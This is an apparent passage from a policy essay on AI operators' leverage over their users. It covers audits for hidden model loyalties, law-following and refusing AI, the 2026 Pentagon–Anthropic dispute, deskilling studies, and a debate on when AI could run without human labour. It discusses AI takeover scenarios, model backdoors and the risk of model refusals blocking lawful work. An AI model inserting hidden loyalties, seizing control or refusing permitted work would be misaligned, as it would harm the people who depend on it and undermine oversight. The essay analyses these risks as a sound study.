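Public ownership removes the private operator and its reasons for making demands, but people still depend on the system. Unless courts and a legislature stop it, an elected government that owns the only AI system can still threaten to cut off a city or a newspaper.

Forethought advises governments against merging AI development into one national project unless they need to do so to reduce other dangers. A single project would be as hard to inspect as a supplier far ahead of its rivals. If a government went ahead anyway, Forethought would prefer a partnership with private companies to full nationalisation. It would also let several organisations sell access to the resulting models, and have legislators, courts and perhaps allied countries supervise the project.

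Another proposal keeps the operator privately owned but gives the public a claim on its income through taxes or shares. This protects people's living standards if they lose their jobs to AI, but it strengthens their bargaining position less than one might expect.

Suppose users have lost their older methods, so that u is −100, and the operator can earn s = 40 elsewhere. Without a public claim, the operator gets 120 and users end with −20. Now give users half of everything the operator earns, from any source. If the two sides fail to agree, users have −100 + 20 = −80 and the operator keeps 20. A deal still produces 100 in total, so the gain from making one is

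100 − (−80) − 20 = 160.

Each side takes half of that gain. Users end with −80 + 80 = 0, and the operator ends with 20 + 80 = 100. Users are only 20 better off, less than the 60, or half of the original payment, that one might have expected them to recover. The operator has raised its price from 120 to 200, knowing that it will keep half.

A cap on the price would prevent this. The cap and the public's share both depend on a court that the operator must obey, so neither would help much against an operator that controls the police.

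### Outside audits

Audits help authorities stop an abuse in time by showing them what an AI system can do, whom it obeys and who has been using it, but audits don't provide a fallback.

Forethought wants independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced both. It also recommends that the developer divide the work of building a model among separate teams, have several people review every change to the code, and store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places so that anyone can check whether the model has been altered. A test team should try to bypass all these protections under realistic conditions. The protections have to withstand senior executives in particular, because they are most able to demand an exception.

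OpenAI let in outside investigators after the attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research worked on the case over six days and published a 91-page report. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI gave them access voluntarily and had no legal obligation to make so much detail public. The investigation is good evidence that outsiders can learn a lot in a short time when a company cooperates, but a chief executive planning a coup would not give them access.

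Even a thorough audit needs somebody to act on it. Forethought proposes sharing the results with employees, officials and legislators from all major parties, and protecting whistleblowers. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. But if colleagues understood the safeguards' purpose, removing them would be conspicuous and damaging to the leader, and some leaders might never consider a coup unless they saw an easy opportunity.

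### AI that refuses

The remaining remedy tries to restore the possibility of disobedience, which is lost when automation replaces human workers. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal orders. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally whether or not the law permits it.

Today the law mostly punishes the person who gives an illegal order. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this will often be inadequate once AI agents carry out the orders, so they want the law to place duties on the agents directly. They argue that victims may be unable to trace an agent's actions to anyone, that officials often have legal immunity, and that someone who seizes power also controls the prosecutors. An agent could have legal duties without having rights or counting as a person. For example, a court could treat it as bound by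 criminal law without letting it own property. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, such as those that might conduct surveillance or make arrests.

An AI workforce that obeyed the law would make many threats harder to carry out, because it would refuse to falsify election results or fire on protesters. But the law has gaps. Forethought notes that judges may not yet have settled what a law means, and that some steps towards a coup, such as inserting a hidden loyalty, may not be illegal at all. A leader could also change the law first. And an operator would usually be within its rights to end a hospital's month-to-month contract, so a law-following system would cut the hospital off.

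Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, goes beyond legality. It starts from the dependence on other people's cooperation that Hume and Sharp described. Illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed "many hands", and Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of them and refuse to help, as people could.

To judge whether a person's bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider how they are trying to gain it, whether courts, elections or a free press could still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A candidate who wins votes with a better programme easily passes these tests, while someone who secretly builds a loyalty into other people's AI systems fails all three. In the most flagrant cases, Claude must refuse to help, whatever arguments it hears.

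This moves the veto to whoever trains the model. A developer can retrain a model, but no commander can change every soldier's conscience overnight, because soldiers learn right and wrong from parents, teachers, priests and friends. Anthropic's constitution covers only its widely available, general-purpose Claude models, and the company also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

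Narayanan and Kapoor object to this whole approach. They consider it a form of nonproliferation for a developer to train systems to enforce its own safety policies because it doesn't trust users. They also doubt that it works, since a model often lacks information about how its output will be used. A criminal who wants to trick an office worker can ask for a persuasive email, and the model has no way to distinguish it from an advertisement. Similarly, someone plotting a coup could divide the work into hundreds of innocent-looking tasks. In response to this problem, Forethought proposes keeping records across many sessions and having people review them for patterns, though a chief executive might control the records too.

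If nobody could override Claude's refusals, Claude itself would be dictating terms whenever it refused a lawful order by mistake. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to refuse openly, as a conscientious objector would, and not to lie, sabotage work or resist retraining. This keeps Claude under human control, but it also allows a determined developer to remove the objection.

The veto would be safer if the developer did not hold it alone. Any change to a model's rules could require approval from several independent groups, and the public could read the rules and the test results. Forethought also suggests that AI systems should alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. A president would then need the cooperation of the auditors and engineers who controlled the changes. But there would be far fewer of them than the soldiers they replaced, and they would be easier to bribe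 or frighten.

### Binding duties and voluntary pledges

Ordinary criminal law already forbids extortion and armed rebellion, including when a person uses AI to commit them. Newer laws address some of the conditions that make coercion possible, mostly by requiring disclosure.

| Measure | What it does | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, in application since January 2025 | Obliges banks and other financial firms to keep tested plans for leaving technology suppliers that support critical functions | Yes |
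| EU Data Act, in application since September 2025 | Obliges cloud providers to help customers move to another provider | Yes |
| EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, in application since August 2025 | Oblige developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Yes |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers | Yes |
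| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | States how Anthropic wants its models to behave, including refusal to help with illegitimate power | No |
| OpenAI's admission of outside investigators in 2026 | Gave three researchers access to information about one attack | No |

None of the four laws caps the price of an AI service, gives every user a right to it, or requires models to refuse to help with a coup. An AI operator is therefore much freer than AT&T was after 1934. The financial rule comes closest to addressing the loss of fallbacks, because a bank that uses AI for a critical function has to plan how it would manage without the supplier. But the bank could plan to switch to another AI company, which would leave it dependent on AI.

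California's law makes some pledges partly binding. A large developer writes its own safety framework, but the state can fine it up to a million dollars for each violation of the published framework. The developer may revise the framework as long as it publishes and explains the change. The law also defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a company could gain enormous political influence without creating a catastrophic risk under that definition.

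American legislators proposed much stronger measures in 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in response to the attack on Hugging Face and to models with inadequate safeguards, according to the blogger TheZvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence, according to the weekly news round-up *AI #185*. Such a ban would prevent the future that Sparrow fears, but it would not stop people from becoming dependent on less capable systems. Officials could safely use a legal power to switch a system off only while hospitals, banks and ministries were able to work without that system.

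## Whether a supplier, or AI itself, can be replaced

In 2026 the US military replaced Anthropic's AI models, which it had relied on in wartime, with those of other companies. The change took about seven months and is the clearest recent test of whether a large user can leave an AI operator. Evidence on whether people could manage without AI altogether is scarcer and comes mostly from small studies of doctors, programmers and students.

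### How long a leading model stays ahead

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the most capable AI model changed 17 times, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The typical leader stayed in front for about seven weeks. The leading company changed less often, because a developer sometimes overtook its own earlier model, but the figures don't suggest that any company could count on a lasting lead.

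An operator whose model is only slightly ahead has little leverage over its customers, because one who switches to the second-best model gives up only a few weeks or months of progress. Some very large customers seem willing to switch just to save money. Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono*, citing a report by The Information, says that managers at Meta and Microsoft have asked employees to use Anthropic's Claude models less. Claude was costing the two companies billions of dollars a year, and they have their own tools.

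In Epoch's 2026 data, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best models overall. In late 2024, Epoch used a different method and estimated the gap at about a year. A business that lost its supplier could therefore switch to an open-weight model about as good as the best model of four months earlier, if it had the chips to run it.

Both figures come from tests of what models can do and don't include the work of replacing a model in a system that people use every day. The customer has to reconnect databases, rewrite instructions and check the new model for mistakes that the old one didn't make. If the customer's work is secret, security officials also have to approve the new model.

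### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, had fewer restrictions than the public one. The Pentagon could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and hack enemy networks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks without a human decision.

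Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the two sides fell out. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

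Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called these concerns understandable when he met Amodei on 24 February 2026, but he objected to a supplier having a say. He said the Pentagon had many other vendors and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the president make companies put defence orders first.

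Lin noticed that the threats contradict each other. Compelling a company to supply the government implies that its product is essential, while the label implies that it is dangerous.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it". In the same post he gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase Claude out, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties if it was not helpful in the meantime. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the Pentagon used Claude in the campaign.

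The best argument on the Pentagon's side concerns accountability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports Trump's policies, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but not that it may become embedded in military systems and still keep a private veto over lawful operations. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. His argument would be very strong if the government had no other supplier, because the company's refusal would then settle the matter for the whole country.

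Thayer's case is weaker here because Anthropic was asking to keep terms that the Pentagon had already accepted, and the Pentagon could buy from others. It is weakest on domestic surveillance because it depends on officials answering to the public, and a government that watches its critics closely enough may no longer have to do so.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first law, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a military system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do either, and concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it. The restrictions had been in place for about two years, and nobody called them a security risk until Hegseth did so after the quarrel became public. The day after he signed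 the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin struck down the designation along with Hegseth's wider order to contractors. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, which nobody had disputed.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on the second law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the developer's motives. The majority also found that the Pentagon had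 acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, and noted that officials had tolerated the company's campaigning for years.

The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Government users had run into refusals before. In the case Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the public version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and might send updates.

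Henderson thought Congress meant to stop hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a security risk for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith. National Law Review adds that an ordinary software company might be labeled one just because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

The ruling makes it harder to rely on AI refusals as a safeguard against misuse by governments. American agencies now have a legal ground for excluding a developer that, like Anthropic, trains its models to refuse some official requests. The full appeals court could change that. Anthropic asked it on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.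 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has overturned rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How long the switch took

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude soon after Trump's order. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. But it is easier to stop using a tool than to replace it. The health department told its staff to find out what depended on Claude and to look for alternatives.

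The Pentagon took much longer. In early March it gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Later that month The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and still in use for the bombing of Iran. In June Michael said that the move away from Claude was about two-thirds complete and that models from OpenAI and Google were taking over with little disruption, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Pentagon did not confirm that it had stopped using Claude until early October.

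People familiar with the matter told the BBC that Pentagon staff had been using Claude until the week before that announcement, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir that sorts military intelligence. Analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage, and Claude and other language models then helped them pick out possible targets and write one-page summaries for their superiors. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that such tools are hard to remove once an organisation has built them into its systems.

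At Epoch's rate of one change every seven weeks, a different AI model would have taken the lead about four times during those seven months. The Pentagon had good alternatives throughout and still could not switch quickly, so the time a switch takes may depend more on the customer's own systems than on the alternatives available.

Replacing Claude may not have required seven months. The Pentagon was fighting a war and had reason not to disturb a working system, and Claude kept working while engineers replaced it. But the switch was easier because the Pentagon already had contracts with several suppliers and Anthropic had offered to help. A government that had to start with an unknown company might wait much longer, since Anthropic had needed 18 months of vetting to get its top-secret clearance.

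The Pentagon was also safe from a sudden cut-off. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a Claude Gov model once the Pentagon has it. Most businesses lack this protection because they use AI over the internet, on computers that the supplier or its partners control.

### Who had the leverage

Being hard to replace won Anthropic no concessions from the Pentagon. The company kept its two restrictions, but it lost the customer and spent months in court. It could afford to refuse the Pentagon's demand because it had many other buyers, and the appeals court noted that its reported value had risen above $900 billion since the ban. It could have imposed a demand of its own only if the Pentagon had been unable to do without it.

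The government could do more damage than an ordinary customer because its threats also affected Anthropic's business with other customers. If the measures stood in full, the company expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and to lose billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred corporate customers wrote to ask what the label meant for them. One partner dropped Claude for a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

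Whether this was coercion depends partly on which court was right. If Lin is correct, the government threatened penalties it had no right to impose, which meets London and Heidari's condition for a coercive threat. Under the appeals court's reasoning, the second designation looks more like a buyer refusing a seller's terms, though few buyers can also issue a national security warning when they refuse.

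The government's need for Claude limited how far it would go in its dispute with Anthropic. In April Anthropic offered its new Mythos model to selected organisations to help find security flaws, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos around that time. Pentagon staff used it throughout the dispute, according to the BBC's sources. On 27 October the government's purchasing agency agreed a new discount for civilian bodies, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. A customer can thus be willing to forgive a good deal when only one supplier has an ability it needs, at least until a rival catches up.

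So in 2026 a government with several suppliers could discipline one of them, though slowly and with some legal difficulty. That offers some reassurance to people who fear that AI companies will dictate terms to states. It is less reassuring to people who fear what states will do with AI, because competition also helps a government find a supplier that raises fewer objections. According to Hegseth, the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

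### Starlink in Ukraine

After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's army came to depend on SpaceX's Starlink satellites for internet access, and no other company offered anything comparable. In September, SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for the service and asked the Pentagon to take over the cost, which might be nearly $400 million over the next year. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, withdrew the request in October after CNN reported it, and the Pentagon later signed a contract for the service.

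Accounts differ on how Musk used his control over the network. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea to prevent a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that the area had no coverage at the time and that he had refused an emergency request to provide it, and Isaacson corrected his account. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had cut coverage in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine during an offensive in late September 2022. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

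Even by Musk's own account, the head of a foreign company decided whether an army could carry out an attack. Anthropic had no comparable power over the Pentagon because it had handed over a finished model, whereas SpaceX runs its satellites itself and can quickly change where they work. The Pentagon could also turn to a rival supplier or threaten Anthropic with American law, and Ukraine had neither option with SpaceX. Most AI services today are run the way Starlink is, so a small country that bought one from abroad would be closer to Ukraine's position than to the Pentagon's.

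### Whether people can still do the work

Ukraine needed a second satellite network, but if a profession had forgotten how to work without AI, adding a second AI company would not help. A few researchers have begun to measure whether people lose their skills this way.

The best-known study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), followed 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on the doctors did some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the change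 and the three months after it.

| Examinations | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom unaided doctors found adenomas fell by 6 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive and motivated without them.

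A serious weakness of the study is that other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The last row of the table is another reason to doubt that lost skill is the whole explanation. If it were, one would expect doctors with AI to do at least as well as they had before it arrived, yet they found adenomas in slightly fewer patients. That difference is small enough to be chance, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also explain it.

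Even if AI caused the whole drop, that would not show that the doctors could no longer work without it, since they still found adenomas in more than a fifth of their patients. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The drop might instead reflect a lapse of attention that would pass after a few weeks without the software, but the researchers didn't test that.

Beginners may be at greater risk than experts, because someone who has never learned a skill cannot recover it by practising. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment at Anthropic with 52 programmers, most of them junior, who had to use an unfamiliar programming library. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. That group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those who worked alone, and did not finish the programming work significantly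 faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a similar result among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems during practice than students without one, but scored 17 per cent worse than them on a later exam taken without it. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers, did almost no harm. So the loss depends on how people use AI, which schools and employers can influence.

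Both experiments measured learning over hours or weeks. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) examines a slower loss of skill, in a case from before chatbots. An accounting firm had for years used software to handle the records of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Neither the staff nor their managers noticed how much knowledge they had lost until the firm gave up the software and they could no longer do the work properly. This is one firm, but it suggests that an organisation may overestimate how well it could manage without a system until it has to.

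Some skills fade more than others when people rely on automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator without their usual automation. Most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft well, although they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. If the same pattern holds in other fields, AI would be harder to replace, because it mainly takes over mental tasks like these.

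A whole profession would lose its skills more slowly than a single worker, because its older members remember how things used to be done. Suppose careers last 40 years, workers are spread evenly by age, and from today no newcomer learns to work without AI. One-fortieth of today's workers would retire each year, so half would be left after 20 years, and the youngest of them would be in mid-career and could still teach others. After 40 years nobody could, and the profession would have to rebuild its methods from books and recordings. On these assumptions, most professions are decades from completely losing the ability to work without AI, but much sooner they could have too few skilled people to cope if AI suddenly became unavailable.

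### How far firms rely on AI

Survey estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on who is surveyed. In a 2025 McKinsey survey of nearly 2,000 people at companies around the world, 88 per cent said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business, but only about a third said it had begun to spread AI throughout the company. In mid-2025, the US Census Bureau asked a large sample of businesses, most of them small, whether they had used AI in producing goods or services in the previous two weeks, and about 9 per cent said yes.

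Anthropic said in October 2026 that about 500 federal, state and local government bodies in the United States used Claude, and that use by federal civilian agencies had risen about twentyfold in a year, according to Business Today. It also said weekly users of its government version had increased about eightfold since February, when Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures, and they don't show how much of the agencies' work would stop without Claude.

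How widely an organization uses AI can be a poor guide to how much it depends on AI. A firm where everyone drafts emails with AI would be slower without it for a while but would carry on. Another might use AI for a single task, such as approving payments, and have to stop work within a day of losing it. The Pentagon's trouble came from one platform, Maven, while whole civilian departments gave up Claude in a week.

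It would be more useful to know how long firms could keep going if their AI stopped, and how many of their staff have done the work by hand in the past year. The large adoption surveys don't collect this information. The exit plans that EU law now requires banks to have may eventually provide some of it, at least about the loss of a single supplier.

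## Whether AI can run without human work

AI systems depend on people too. If every electrician, chip engineer and power station worker stayed at home, most data centres would soon lose their electricity, and nobody would build new ones. An operator who could ignore customers, voters and soldiers would still need these workers' cooperation. Forecasters disagree by decades about when machines could replace these workers, and nobody has worked out how many of them AI needs in the meantime.

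### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone that she hoped would be harder to quibble over than "artificial general intelligence". Under her definition, AI systems are self-sufficient only if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human died. That would require chips, the power plants and factories that sustain them, and robots to run everything.

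Cotra's definition depends on what people have built as well as what AI could do in principle. An AI system might know how to run a power station and still not count, if people had kept that job for themselves and never given it suitable robots. She doesn't expect AI to stay unequipped for long. She thinks AI companies and chip makers will rush to automate their own production as soon as they can, and that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay them by a couple of years at most.

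Without people, the most urgent job would be repair. Robots would have to replace failed chips and pumps, mend power lines and keep rain out of the data centres. The AI systems could run more copies of themselves on existing hardware for a while by writing more efficient code or training smaller models to imitate the large ones, but adding more copies would eventually require more chips.

AI systems could run without human work only if robots did everything needed to make and power chips, and also built and repaired other robots. Chipmaking starts with quartz, and miners dig the purest grades out of a few sites. Factories refine quartz into silicon, grow the silicon into crystals and slice these into thin wafers. Lithography machines then use light to print circuits on the wafers. The finished chips go into data centres, which need cooling and a large, steady supply of electricity from power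 stations, cables and transformers. To keep growing for centuries, the systems would eventually have to find new materials and sources of energy, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect the grid from solar storms.

Cotra chose such a demanding milestone because she wanted one connected to human extinction. An AI system that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would soon stop working too. An AI system or its operator could dictate terms with much less self-sufficiency. If a data centre has fuel and spare parts for three months, and the hospitals that rely on it can manage for only a week without it, its operator can hold out longer than they can. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for some physical work.

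### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks this is very unlikely. They discussed their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation that the magazine Asterisk published in 2026. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

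Simple robots have spread much more slowly than Lee expected. About six years before the conversation, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee isn't sure why, though he suspects a mixture of maintenance costs, thin profits and the work of making the robots more reliable. He also points out that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

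Lee and Cotra disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Lee emphasises their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can lift a fragile object with exactly the right force, which is much harder for a machine than dancing. Clara Collier, who led the conversation, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors to collect the training data they would need. Others reply that robots could combine several cruder sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that see less well than people do. Cotra suspects that the bigger problem is the AI controlling the robots. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful, which would give manufacturers a reason to build many more.

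Robots' motors would still wear out, however capable AI became. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If an AI population needed 100 million robots and each lasted ten years, factories would have to build 10 million replacements a year, which would be a large but possible industry. If each lasted a week, they would have to build 5.2 billion a year, and most of the robots would probably be building or repairing other robots.

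AI systems might also lack the knowledge needed to make chips. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down, such as which setting prevents which fault. Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on this work because automating it would be profitable. She also expects future systems to be good at learning from textbooks and from their own mistakes, so they might run a chip plant badly at first and then improve. That answer is more convincing for a system with years to experiment than for one that has just lost its human staff and has a limited stock of working chips.

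Lee and Cotra disagree about how profitable it would be to automate a chip plant. Lee supposes that most of the routine work is already automated, and that people remain because machines break down at night and somebody has to know how to fix them. Replacing those people would save their wages but might not produce many more chips. Cotra thinks the gain would come from building new plants. AI companies already want more chips than the manufacturer TSMC can supply, and Collier noted that American plants struggle to find trained staff. An automated workforce could therefore be worth far more than the wages it saved, if construction is limited by a shortage of skilled people rather than of machines or money.

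Collier also doubted that anyone could separate the AI industry from the rest of the economy. A quartz mine needs lorries and spare tyres, and the firms that make them have less to gain from automation than a chip maker does. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps in automation. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time because developers trained them on very broad material. She thinks robots could learn physical jobs in a similar way.

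Part of the difference between ten years and fifty comes from disagreement about a route that involves few robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligent system might direct laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough intelligence would probably solve the problem eventually, but he thinks it could take decades. He notes that engineers have built aeroplanes that outperform birds in many ways but still can't build anything that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Neither has much evidence, since no such system exists.

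### Humanoid robots in 2026

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. The number is rising fast. Manufacturers shipped about 20,000 in 2025, according to a Bank of America estimate in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Khaleej Times. They shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reported that another firm, IDC, found that China shipped more than 19,000 in the first half of the year, or 77.9 per cent of the world total. That implies a world total of about 24,000, close to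 Counterpoint's 22,000 for the same months.

If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000 humanoid robots. If production then doubles every year, manufacturers will have made 100 million by the end of 2036 and a billion during 2040. Lee thinks getting from a good prototype to that many robots would take ten to twenty years. He and Cotra therefore disagree more about whether today's robots are good enough to count as that prototype than about how fast production can grow.

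Buyers haven't yet found much for humanoid robots to do. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). Many went to research institutions, or to companies that wanted them to generate training data. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in 2026 to theme parks, shops and other public places, while factories and warehouses are still testing whether the robots can be useful.

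At a training centre in southern China, people in headsets guide humanoid robots through jobs such as sorting crates and packing noodles. A novice trainer may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced one about 50. Three of the centre's staff told Reuters that it had no clear way to make a profit. Many of China's humanoid shipments depend on government purchases and subsidies, so they are weak evidence that a robot can replace a worker.

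A Figure 02 humanoid robot worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for eleven months and more than 1,250 hours, and loaded about 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or roughly one every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that it did a single task in a space prepared for it, while the people nearby moved between jobs and dealt with the exceptions. Humanoids tend to slow down or stop when a part changes or lies in an unexpected position. BMW's figures don't show how fast a person would have loaded the same parts.

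Some recent evidence favours Cotra's side. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think*, published in December 2026, reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity, which Lee had thought a distant prospect. The average cost of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's language model Astra was not designed to control machines, but it can teach itself to paint with a robot arm. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

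Executives and researchers who spoke to Reuters praised China's robot hardware but complained about the robots' intelligence, which supports Cotra's view of the bottleneck. The need for reliability supports Lee's view, because doing a job once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, particularly in a dusty factory or outdoors, where much of the work of mining and power supply takes place. *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon*, published in Lee's newsletter Understanding AI in August 2026, notes that the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes at most, whereas rebuilding an engine takes hours and requires keeping track of what is already done.

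### How many people AI needs

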